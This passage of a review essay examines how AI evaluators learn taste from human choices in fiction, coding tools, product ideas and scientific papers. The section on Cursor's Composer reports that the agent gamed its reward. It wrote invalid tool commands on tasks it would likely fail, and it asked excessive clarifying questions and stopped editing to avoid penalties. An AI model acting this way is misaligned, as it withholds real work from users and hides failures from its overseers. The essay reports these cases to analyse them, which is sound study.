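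One generator had provided too little variety for testing machine-written stories, so Spangher and colleagues used three families of language model and six sets of instructions to produce 18 stories per prompt, and mixed in human-written ones. On average, the story ranked highest by the trained model came at about the 70th percentile when ranked by the written criteria, while the story ranked highest by the criteria came at only the 60th percentile when ranked by the trained model. The researchers take this to mean that selecting by written criteria loses the unstated part of taste, while selecting by the trained model keeps most of what the criteria measure.

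For one prompt, a story about a necromancer, the criteria favoured a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with rising stakes and a payoff, while the trained model favoured a first-person account with a distinctive voice and no dialogue. Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria tended to favour escalation, payoff and dialogue, and the trained model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

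The evidence for this loss is indirect. No reader judged the machine-written stories, so either predictor could be wrong about them. Some of the asymmetry is also built in, because the trained model can take the criteria's scores as input, but nothing it learns feeds back into the criteria. The researchers did not train a generator on either predictor, so they did not measure how much would be lost under strong optimisation.

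### Showy prose and casual raters

Training directly on people's choices also has a problem if those people read carelessly. A common complaint about AI fiction is that it has too many "eyeball kicks", the poet Allen Ginsberg's term for the jolt a reader gets from two clashing images side by side. An invented example is "Her grief was a cathedral of static." The line is striking at first, but the reader learns little about the woman or her grief, and a page of such lines is tiring.

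According to the complaint, the problem comes from how companies collect feedback. A casual rater who compares many short passages notices a striking image immediately, but is less likely to notice that it does not fit the character or that nothing in the plot depends on it. The reward model learns to associate such images with preferred passages, and the generator produces more of them. The result would be comparable to the over-saturated pictures that came from training on HPSv2.

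The explanation is plausible, but the evidence on readers' votes is mixed. The winning stories that Fein and colleagues read often relied on twists and punchlines, which are also quick to notice. But the model that Spangher and colleagues trained partly on such votes preferred subtext and ambiguity to obvious payoffs. Forum members who choose to read whole stories may be better judges than people paid to compare passages. To settle the question, researchers could train one generator on quick ratings of excerpts and another on ratings from people who had finished the story, then have experienced readers compare the two generators' stories.

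### Searching for good stories of different kinds

Even when a careful reader does the scoring, a generator that always aims for the highest score tends to lose variety, as the image generators did. Writers who rely on one model can also produce less varied work. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated those writers' stories as more creative, but the stories were more alike than those written without help.

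Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) built variety into the search in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (QDAIF). Their method keeps a grid of stories, arranged, for example, from horror to romance along one side and from tragic to happy endings along the other. In each step, a language model writes a variation on a story from the grid. A language model then rates the new story's quality and assigns it to a cell. The new story replaces the one already in that cell only if its rating is higher, so a tragic romance can't displace a horror story with a happy ending.

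In experiments with opinion pieces, short stories and poems, QDAIF filled more of the grid with highly rated texts than searches that didn't protect variety. Human readers agreed reasonably well with the model's ratings. QDAIF also helps avoid near-identical candidates, because it keeps starting from different kinds of stories instead of asking for the same story again.

The method preserves only the kinds of variety that its designers chose for the grid. If every story used the same narrator's voice, a grid of genres and endings would not correct it. The evaluator was also a language model following instructions, so it had the biases of such models. Replacing it with an evaluator trained on readers' choices would combine QDAIF's variety with better judgement of quality, although over-optimisation could still occur within each cell.

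### Readers' comparisons of AI and human prose

None of these experiments compared the stories a system selected with good human writing. A 2024 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues found that stories by language models were three to ten times less likely to pass experts' tests than stories by professional authors. More recent comparisons are more favourable to AI.

In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), a language model wrote scripts for short dramas using skills it had learned from up to 20 novels. Five readers, two of whom co-wrote the study, compared scripts written with and without those skills, and preferred the ones written with them in 49 of 75 judgements. A professional screenwriter also preferred the AI script to the human original in 9 of 15 pairs. Random choices would favour the AI script at least that often about 30% of the time, so this result is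 only suggestive.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a much larger comparison. Three AI models and writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes imitated the styles of 50 award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Then 159 readers, including both MFA students and members of the public, compared the excerpts without knowing who had written them.

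When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the MFA students strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and lower values mean a preference for the human writing. Other readers' preferences were mixed. This fits the complaint about casual raters, since general readers were more tolerant of prose that trained readers disliked.

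The researchers then continued ChatGPT's training on each author's complete works, a process called fine-tuning. The MFA students now preferred the AI's excerpts, with an odds ratio of 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style and 1.87 for quality. Other readers' preferences also shifted toward the AI's excerpts. Fine-tuning had removed many of the clichés and other features typical of AI prose, and AI-detection software flagged 3% of the excerpts written after fine-tuning, compared with 97% of the earlier ones.

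This is good evidence that AI can produce short literary passages that people prefer to expert human work. But it doesn't test whether AI can learn to select good passages, because the improvement came from fine-tuning the generator to write like a particular author, and no evaluator learned from readers' choices. The excerpts were also too short to test whether a plot holds together, and the human writers were imitating other authors' styles instead of using their own.

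Fine-tuning on different authors would still give an evaluator better stories to choose from, because it raises the generator's average quality and makes its candidates more varied.

### Could taste that resists words keep AI below human level?

Spangher and colleagues speculate that AI may never surpass humans in fields such as creative writing, where preferences are hardest to express. They draw partly on the sociologist Harry Collins, who argues that some knowledge belongs to a group whose members keep changing its norms, so a person has to take part in the group to keep up. Spangher and colleagues add that a story can establish that writer and reader share an understanding, and that spelling this understanding out would destroy it.

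Their own measurements give little support to this limit. The articulability gap is the difference between two machine predictors, and the better one is a language model with 8 billion parameters that learned from people's choices. So even if the gap reflects taste that is hard to put into words, a fairly small model has already learned it from examples.

The trained model may have missed part of readers' taste, but the study does not test this. A test would need experienced readers to predict the votes on the same stories. If they reached 90%, compared with the model's 79%, that would suggest they recognize something the model missed. If they did no better than the model, the remaining error might be due to luck and differences in individual taste.

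Changing norms are a more serious problem. An evaluator trained on last year's votes will miss this year's fashions, much as TuneJury misjudged new music generators. Regular retraining would help it follow readers' taste, but only after that taste had changed. To lead a change in taste, a system would have to publish stories unlike those readers had already rewarded and learn from their response.

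The argument about shared understanding depends on what readers value. In the blind comparison by Chakrabarty and colleagues, readers could judge only the words, and they often preferred the machine-written ones. Someone reading a love letter also cares who wrote it, and better wording would not make up for the wrong author. An evaluator trained on anonymous stories cannot learn to judge that part of a text's value.

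## Engineering: learning from the code and product ideas people accept

Programmers who use AI accept or reject its code many times a day. Unlike votes for human-written stories, these choices are about the system's own output, and each arrives within seconds. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses them to train Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and programmers press the Tab key to accept a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes the training and reports that Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

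### When a suggestion is worth showing

One solution is a separate evaluator that blocks weak suggestions. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, scored each suggestion using a formula with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Jain's best guess is that the score estimated the chance that the user would accept the suggestion.

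Cursor instead trained the generator itself by reinforcement learning, with users' choices as the reward and no reward model in between. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns a reward of a, a refused one costs a penalty of b, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

p × a − (1 − p) × b

This is positive when p × (a + b) is greater than b, so a suggestion is worth showing only if

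p > b/(a + b)

In Jain's example, a is 0.75 and b is 0.25, which gives a threshold of 25%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of a to b, so equal values would give 50%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The model isn't told the acceptance probability p. If users accept 40% of suggestions in some kind of situation, the average reward for showing one is 0.15, and training makes the model show them more often. If users accept only 10%, the average reward is −0.15, and the model learns to show nothing.

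The formula behind each training step is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model. So after every update, Cursor sends the new version to its paying customers and collects their responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The same remedy for outdated feedback worked in the Pong experiment.

### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures refer to the same flow of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and mainly gained fewer interruptions. A filter that removed 21% of the old suggestions, all ones users would have refused, would have raised the acceptance rate by 27%. No filter is that accurate, so some of the remaining suggestions probably improved too, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

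*Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* reports similar numbers from a different method. A language model graded Copilot's suggestions against written criteria, and GitHub used those grades as the training reward. Users' choices came in later, when GitHub tested the best candidate models on a small share of real requests to decide which to release. Nearly thirty candidates failed to replace the existing model over one summer. The version that replaced it showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total. GitHub had also made the suggestions appear faster, and the two products started from different levels, so we can't tell from comparing them which kind of feedback trains a better model.

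Neither result is much evidence about the quality of the code. A programmer accepts a suggestion before running it, which makes acceptance a prejudgement in Silver and Sutton's sense. Jain gives no figures for bugs or for how much of the accepted code programmers later deleted. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment approved many wrong programs even with several minutes to check each one.

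Tab's task also limits what it can learn from acceptance, because it predicts what the programmer is about to do and gets the most reward for code the programmer already had in mind. A better but unexpected solution may look like a mistake and receive a penalty. A model trained this way can save programmers a lot of typing without producing better engineering ideas than theirs.

### How Composer avoided penalties

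Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out a request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects users' interactions with the current version, converts their responses into rewards, updates the model, and releases the new version if it passes a set of tests.

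In a trial on live users, this training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the code and dissatisfied replies 3.13% less common. These gains are small. But whether an edit remains is a better measure than whether someone pressed a key to accept it, because bad code has had time to cause trouble, although bugs that nobody notices can still remain.

The training also taught Composer two ways to avoid penalties. One was to write invalid tool commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Composer uses tools, such as the one for reading files, by writing commands in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so these failures never counted against Composer. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as negative examples.

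Composer also learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, since requests can be ambiguous, but the reward function did not penalise asking too many, and Composer edited code less and less often. Cursor's staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of editing. They have not published the new formula.

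The threshold for Tab helps explain both problems. When the chance of success is below b/(a + b), an attempt has a negative expected reward, so any action that earns 0 is better. For Tab, that action was to show nothing, as Cursor wanted. But a broken command doesn't help someone who has asked Composer to repair a program, because they need an attempt or a useful question.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done, and that each attempt becomes a bug report for the training system. This is convincing for failures that users can see. But the reward did not penalize the excessive questions, and Cursor found the problem only by monitoring a different metric. A hidden fault in accepted code could keep earning rewards for much longer.

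The researchers expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Cursor has also expanded training that does not depend on users' opinions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, the model of that name was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, including some that rewarded it for writing code that passed tests.

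### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

Maintainers, who are responsible for a software project, apply a stricter standard than a programmer pressing Tab to accept a suggestion. Before they merge a change, they consider whether it works and whether other people will be able to understand and modify it later. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work in response to comments.

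The coding company Cognition based a benchmark, FrontierCode, on the maintainers' standard. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are "blockers", which a change must meet before the maintainer would merge it. A change that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other change scores the weighted share of criteria it meets.

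Programs check most of the criteria, including whether the code works and whether it leaves unrelated files alone. They also run the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where the tests should fail if they can detect the fault. A language model grades readability and design. The task writers looked for weaknesses in the grading by trying to get good scores with deliberately wrong solutions.

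One task asked for a new function to print every warning in a program. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first through the new function and printed the others directly to the same place. The output was correct, so running the program would not have revealed a problem. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place, a flaw the maintainer had made a blocker.

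Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers than the previous version. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as finding the same bug in a second place that the request did not mention. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5%, while the score of Kimi K3, a weaker model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in Anthropic's tests, according to The Geek's *Anthropic выпустила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2*.

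Because a change that meets every blocker can score less than 100%, at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's attempts must have met them all. Cognition gives no score for human programmers, so we do not know how a skilled contributor would compare. Human work that maintainers accepted might not get a perfect score either. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the code that the project merged, and its reviewers often found subtle faults in the merged code, including a security vulnerability in one case.

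An evaluator trained on merge decisions would therefore learn some of the maintainers' mistakes. Merged code can also be the wrong training material for a particular job. GitHub first trained its edit-suggestion model on changes that its own programmers had submitted for review, and the model did worse than an ordinary language model. Finished changes leave out half-written lines and abandoned attempts, and they contain almost no examples of when to suggest nothing. The trained model tended not to edit unfinished code. GitHub got better results by training on a smaller, carefully chosen record of volunteers' editing sessions.

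### Screening ideas from contests

A company cannot run a product idea to see whether it works, and building a prototype costs far more than reading a paragraph. Many companies collect ideas through public contests and pay experts to choose among them. Bell, Pescher and colleagues tested whether a statistical model could do some of the experts' work in *Can AI Help in Ideation?* (*Marketing Science*, 2024). They used 4,191 ideas, all written by people, from 21 contests that the innovation company Hyve had run for clients such as Lufthansa and Volkswagen. They counted an idea as good if experts put it on the contest's shortlist of 12 to 30 ideas.

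The researchers tried 14 predictors, including the length of an idea, how often its words appear together on web pages about the contest's topic, how far its subject matter differs from that of the other ideas, and whether the people its author had exchanged comments with also commented on one another's ideas. They combined the predictors using LASSO, a form of regression that drops those that add little. They repeatedly fitted the model to 20 contests and tested it on the remaining one. The model ranked a random shortlisted idea above a random rejected one 73% of the time.

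At the best cut-off, the model removed 44% of all ideas and lost 14% of the good ones. Removing the same number at random would have lost 44% of the good ones. Hyve's director had said that clients would be satisfied if a model removed 25% of ideas and lost no more than 15% of the good ones, so the model removed far more than required and stayed within the limit on losses. Good ideas were about 1.5 times as common in the remaining 56% as in the full set. But Bell and colleagues conclude that the model could not replace experts in choosing the best ideas.

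The predictor that did most of the work was a new one called Word Atypicality:

atypicality = 1 − (words the idea shares with the other ideas / all the different words in either)

Despite its name, this measure depends heavily on length. Suppose the other ideas in a contest contain 2,000 different words. An idea with 100 different words, 90 of which also appear in the others, has an atypicality of 0.955. An idea with only 20 different words, all of them shared, has an atypicality of 0.99, so the model would remove it first even though it has no unusual words. The researchers acknowledge that the measure works by screening out short, poorly developed ideas. A plain word count was almost as accurate, but contestants could easily get past it by padding their entries.

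Managers had also rated some of the ideas on separate qualities. Atypicality correlated at −0.31 with how well an idea was communicated but only −0.19 with its sales potential. The model may therefore have learned mainly to recognise full, clear descriptions, a bias the researchers say the experts might share. A model with that bias would be a poor judge of machine-written ideas, like an evaluator that relies on polished prose.

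For companies unwilling to lose a winner, the researchers developed a two-step version that removed 21% of the ideas but kept every contest's first-place idea. It could have kept them all by luck, because the researchers tried 3,283 combinations of predictors and cut-offs for the first step, and ten of the contests had only 12 winners between them.

In another contest, a consumer goods company received 2,947 ideas, and its own experts chose five to fund. Hyve's experts then reviewed the same ideas without knowing which had been funded. They rejected 62% of the ideas, including four of the five funded ones. Screening by Word Atypicality alone could also reject 62% while keeping all five.

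Judged by the company's choices, the model did better than the outside experts in this contest. But the experts' poor result could easily be chance, because there were only five winners and a random selection of the same size would also miss at least four of them 37% of the time. The model's success is harder to attribute to luck, because a random selection would keep all five less than 1% of the time, although the researchers tested eight versions of the model on this contest. Hyve's experts and the company's may also have wanted different things, because Hyve's could keep every idea they considered good, while the company had to pick a few to pay for.

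### Choosing among ChatGPT's product ideas

*Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen* (Girotra, Meincke and colleagues, 2023), a study from the Wharton School, compared product ideas from people and from a language model. The human ideas were 200 that students on a product design course had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had to invent a physical product for college students that would sell for less than $50. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, produced 100 ideas from essentially the same instructions, and another 100 after seeing seven student ideas that had been popular in a separate class.

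College-age Americans recruited online then said how likely they would be to buy each product. About 20 people rated each idea, and the researchers converted their answers to a scale from 0% ("definitely would not purchase") to 100% ("definitely would purchase"). The students' ideas averaged 40.4%. GPT-4's first hundred ideas averaged 46.8%, and the hundred it wrote after seeing examples averaged 49.3%. GPT-4 wrote half of all the ideas but 35 of the 40 best-rated ones. The top-rated idea, a compact printer, scored 70%, according to USC Annenberg, though some of its lead was probably luck because so few people rated each idea. In separate ratings, people found the students' ideas more novel.

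By 2023, people already preferred a model's product ideas to those of good students, at least when judging written descriptions. Professional designers might have done better than the students. The buyers' ratings, not ChatGPT, identified the 35 ideas. Human feedback did help the model in one small way, because the seven popular examples seem to have raised the average, but that didn't require a trained evaluator.

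Girotra and colleagues expected the hard part of innovation to shift from producing ideas to choosing among them, and they thought language models were not yet well suited to choosing. A person working with ChatGPT could produce about 800 ideas an hour, compared with 20 for a person working alone. The researchers cite earlier work showing that no single person, expert or novice, is particularly good at estimating an idea's value, but that the average opinion of about 15 potential customers is reliable. Collecting 15 ratings for each of the 800 ideas would take 12,000 ratings. An evaluator that could predict the averages would make most of those ratings unnecessary.

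*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) argues that a company's success depends on its best idea, not its average one, because it can discard the weak ones. But the best-of-n formula implies that having more ideas to choose from helps only if the company's evaluator can tell which are good.

Researchers have been cautious about letting language models choose ideas. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) covered 61 studies, 46 of which included an evaluation stage. Language models helped evaluate ideas in 21 of those, but only nine studies relied on them alone. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) compared six leading models as judges and warns against treating them as interchangeable, so a company's choice of model could affect which product it develops. It also raises the possibility that people who see many of these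 evaluations will adopt the models' standards. Their ratings would then be less useful as an independent check, and later models might learn from those ratings.

No published study appears to follow AI product ideas into the market. Girotra and colleagues asked people whether they would buy the products, but respondents did not have to spend any money. The contests provide no sales figures for rejected ideas, because companies do not develop them. If an evaluator is trained on the experts' choices, its training data therefore contain no evidence that the experts rejected a good product. A company could collect such evidence by making small batches of cheap products from a random sample of the rejected ideas and selling them alongside the chosen ones.

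## Science: learning from citations and journal decisions

Science leaves a fuller record of choices than product development, where companies rarely learn whether an idea they rejected was any good. Scientists cite the earlier papers they use, and journals of known standing choose which papers to publish. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an evaluator on citations and then used it to train a generator of research ideas. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they measure that potential by a paper's expected citations.

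### Scientific Judge

The researchers started with 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv up to 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield with similar dates, because some fields cite more than others and older papers have had longer to collect citations. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

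The evaluator, Scientific Judge, is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, reasons in words, and predicts which one has more citations. Like the image generators, it is trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It receives no criteria for good research. In one case, it correctly chose a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on synthetic training data, partly because it predicted that optimisation methods would stay useful for longer.

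The main test used 1,000 new pairs with wider citation gaps, in which one paper had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. The best Scientific Judge model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6%, and the 11-pair difference could easily be chance. Scientific Judge did better than GPT-5.4 in mathematics and physics but worse in computer science. Training on citations brought a fairly small model up to the level of a strong general-purpose one.

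These scores are not ordinary pairwise accuracies. Tong and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted the answer as correct only if the model chose the right paper both times. Under this rule, random guessing scores 25%, and always choosing the first paper scores 0. The smallest untrained model scored only 5.3%, probably because it usually chose by position. If c is the share of pairs that a model gets right in both orders, its ordinary accuracy must lie between

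c and c + (1 − c)/2

The lower figure applies if the model got every other pair wrong both times, and the higher one if it got each of them right once. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the range is 70% to 85% before training and 83% to 91% after. These ranges overlap, so judging from the scores alone, training could have mostly removed a bias towards one position. For the smallest model, the ranges are 5% to 53% and 62% to 81%, so at least nine points of its gain must come from choosing better.

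### New papers and other measures of success

Tong and colleagues also tested the 30-billion-parameter judge on several other sets of pairs, again counting only answers that were right in both orders. The table gives the scores in percent.

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
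| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| Review scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention to papers | 599 | 78.1 | 86.3 |

The judge still scored 81.4% on the 194 pairs from September to December 2025, all published after the release of the underlying model, so memory of famous papers doesn't explain its result for that year. Some of what it learned carries over between fields. Training only on computer science raised its score in physics from 64.4% to 70.9%, though the version trained on all fields reached 81.2%.

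The highest score in the table comes from the easiest pairs. The researchers used conference submissions only from the top and bottom tenth by review score, and the median difference within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. A system choosing among its own ideas would have to make much finer distinctions.

The researchers tested whether the judge had learned only which people and broad topics attract citations. They built one set of pairs in which both papers came from the same computer scientist, quarter and subfield, and another in which both papers had very similar content. Training still raised scores by 8 to 12 points, which is good evidence that the judge had learned more than that. But no scientists judged any of these pairs, so the experiments do not show whether the judge chooses better than people do.

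Citations are also an imperfect measure of an idea's value. Papers that are cited early can attract more citations because of that lead, as happened with song downloads in the Music Lab experiment. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to accumulate and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first. If such a paper still had few citations when they counted, training would have taught the judge to prefer the more cited paper in the comparison.

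### Judging ideas before the results are known

Abstracts usually report findings, but a system choosing among untested ideas has none to read. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) argue that a judge trained on arbitrary pairs of abstracts can rely on how authors phrase their results or on how popular the topic is. They used a language model to extract only the research goal and the proposed idea from computer science papers, then trained an evaluator to place each idea in one of five citation bands, from almost no citations to 40 or more a year.

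The evaluator chose the right band 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and 20% for guessing. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the true bands. This means that much of what predicts citations is present before the results. The correlation would be lower for an ordinary batch of papers, because few papers get 40 citations a year, and Kale and colleagues used nearly equal numbers from each band.

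An informal experiment with models not trained for this task was much less encouraging. The experimenters took 38 papers from early 2024, all on reinforcement learning algorithms for improving language models' reasoning and all with at least 20 citations. A language model summarised each paper's approach without its results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then compared the summaries in pairs, and the experimenters turned their choices into rankings. All three models were about equally poor at predicting how fast the papers had gathered citations, and more detailed summaries hardly helped. Even when Gemini read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.53 with the actual ranking by citation rate. The experimenters concluded that these models do not have superhuman research taste, although they did not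 measure how well people would do.

The sample was small, and training might have helped the models. But the task was closer to what a researcher faces, because all the papers addressed the same problem, so the models could not use a topic's popularity to find the answer. Scientific Judge's 82.7% probably overstates how well it would choose among a dozen untested ideas for one project. Running it on closely related papers with the results removed would test this directly.

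In *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language models had to forecast outcomes using only evidence from before a cut-off date. One task was to pick which of four papers from the same conference would gain the most citations. Another, among the hardest, was to predict which of four levels of recognition a paper would receive, from ordinary acceptance to a best-paper award. On that task, the best of the 11 models was right only 34% of the time for papers after the cut-off. Ye and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the noise and subjectivity of peer review.

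### Scientific Thinker

Tong and colleagues used their judge, Scientific Judge, to train a generator called Scientific Thinker. The generator reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. During training, it wrote eight ideas for each paper, and a 4-billion-parameter version of the judge compared them in pairs. Each idea's reward was its win rate, as in Pref-GRPO.

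The researchers tested the generator by having its trained and untrained versions each propose a follow-up to the same 200 papers. Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on which proposal would receive more citations. The larger trained generator, with 30 billion parameters, beat its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons, and in 83.0% when the starting papers were newer than those used in training. It also won an average of 54% of comparisons against the three voting models' own proposals, up from 30% before training.

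Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so these win rates measure how promising language models judged the proposals to be. In support of the method, Tong and colleagues report that the three models' majority vote picked the more-cited paper in 84.4% of pairs in their citation test. But those papers reported completed research. An abstract for a study that nobody has done can promise whatever sounds impressive, and training rewarded Scientific Thinker for ideas that a similar judge rated highly. The three voting models may share that judge's mistakes, as other evaluators shared HPSv2's bias toward over-saturated pictures.

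In a control experiment, the researchers trained the same generator using a judge that had not been trained on citations, and it still beat its original version 73.0% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on learning from citations. Using Scientific Judge raised the win rate by another 8.5 percentage points, or 12.5 on the newer papers. Some of that additional gain may reflect better ideas, but the test cannot distinguish them from more persuasive abstracts.

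People have checked the judge's assessments of proposals only on a small scale. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), two annotators predicted which of two proposals would have more impact, and the 30-billion-parameter judge agreed with them in 46 of 60 cases (77%). The annotators, too, were assessing ideas whose outcomes were unknown. Kale and colleagues also trained a generator on their evaluator's scores. The share of its ideas that a majority vote rated as impactful rose from 31% to 52%, but these votes were also based on written ideas.

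Another test is to compare proposals with the research that people went on to do. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for more than 90,000 proposals from six language models. The models often took up a research community's problems and methods but rarely arrived at its concrete approaches, reaching only about 18% of the human level at matching ideas. This test penalises good ideas that nobody else had. However, experts who reviewed a sample gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper, so most of these were probably not good ideas that researchers had missed. Nobody has yet tested Scientific Thinker this way.

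### Predicting a journal's tier from a short pitch

Gong and colleagues trained evaluators on journals' decisions instead of citations, because a journal decides before anyone knows how much influence a paper will have. They sorted the journals in each of eight social sciences into four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair and limited). A language model turned each published article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words describing the research question, the theory and the claimed contribution. The pitch left out the results, the authors and the journal. The evaluator had to name the journal's tier from the pitch, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

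The researchers fine-tuned models on pitches labelled with the correct tier. Each field had between 2,094 and 5,593 training pitches, and all the test articles appeared after June 2025. The best model for each field identified the correct tier for 85.5% of pitches in psychology, 69.5% in economics and between 55% and 68% in the other six fields. Two leading general-purpose models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, averaged 34% and 31% without this training.

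In management, the researchers compared the models with people on a test of 120 pitches, 30 from each tier. They recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who each rated eight pitches, and 174 junior researchers, who each rated about 15.

| Evaluator | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| 11 general-purpose models, average | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
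| Experts, individually | 36.2% |
| Best of the general-purpose models | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Experts, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Four fine-tuned models | 55.0% to 59.2% |

The majority votes exclude pitches on which the leading ratings tied, leaving 89 for the experts and 103 for the junior researchers. On the experts' 89 pitches, a combination of two fine-tuned models was right 62.9% of the time. It was right on 32 pitches that the experts got wrong and wrong on 13 that they got right. Always choosing the correct judgment when the two disagreed would raise accuracy to 77.5%, so the experts still noticed things that the models missed.

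The fine-tuned models also gave useful estimates of their own reliability. In all eight fields, they assigned higher probabilities to their correct answers than to their wrong ones. Their accuracy averaged 94.6% on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident. GPT-5.5's stated confidence was far higher than its accuracy, and the experts were hardly more confident when right than when wrong. Gong and colleagues therefore suggest using the models to sort the clear cases and leaving the uncertain ones to human reviewers.

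### Whether the model judges better than the editors

The fine-tuned models clearly predict journal tiers better than the experts did. Whether they also judge ideas better depends on what the tier measures and whether the comparison was fair to the experts.

The survey asked experts to rate the quality of each idea, but the researchers scored their ratings against the prestige of the journal that published it. Excellent data and writing can get a weak idea into a top journal, and poor execution can leave a good one in a minor journal. Gong and colleagues agree that journal tier is a proxy for a field's judgement, not a measure of merit, but argue that this noise affects every evaluator equally. That is true of random noise, but not of regular patterns in what journals publish. If top journals favour a certain kind of theory for reasons unrelated to quality, the fine-tuned models can learn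 this from thousands of labelled examples, while experts who ignore it score lower.

Each pitch also had only 3.2 expert ratings on average, so the majority vote understates what a large panel could do. Junior researchers gave an average of 21 ratings per pitch, and their majority was right 40.8% of the time. With random samples as small as the expert panel, that fell to 36.1%. More expert ratings would probably help by a similar amount, about 5 points, which is far less than the 17.6 points separating the experts from the best fine-tuned model.

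Having to choose an exact tier may have lowered the experts' scores more than the fine-tuned models'. The experts' agreement on tiers was close to chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.047 (0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement). Agreement was much higher, at 0.307, on a measure that gives credit for near misses. The experts partly agreed about which ideas were better but drew the lines between tiers in different places. The fine-tuned models were trained on 4,479 labelled pitches that showed where the benchmark draws those lines.

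The general-purpose models had the same difficulty. Six of the 11 never called a pitch "limited". GPT-5.2 named the right tier only 31% of the time, but it correctly identified which of two pitches came from the higher tier 78.7% of the time. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's score on the same pairs from 76.0% to 84.3%. Fine-tuning therefore improved the ranking of ideas much less than the exact-tier results suggest. The experts did not take the paired test, which would have been a fairer comparison for them too.

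### Clues in the pitches

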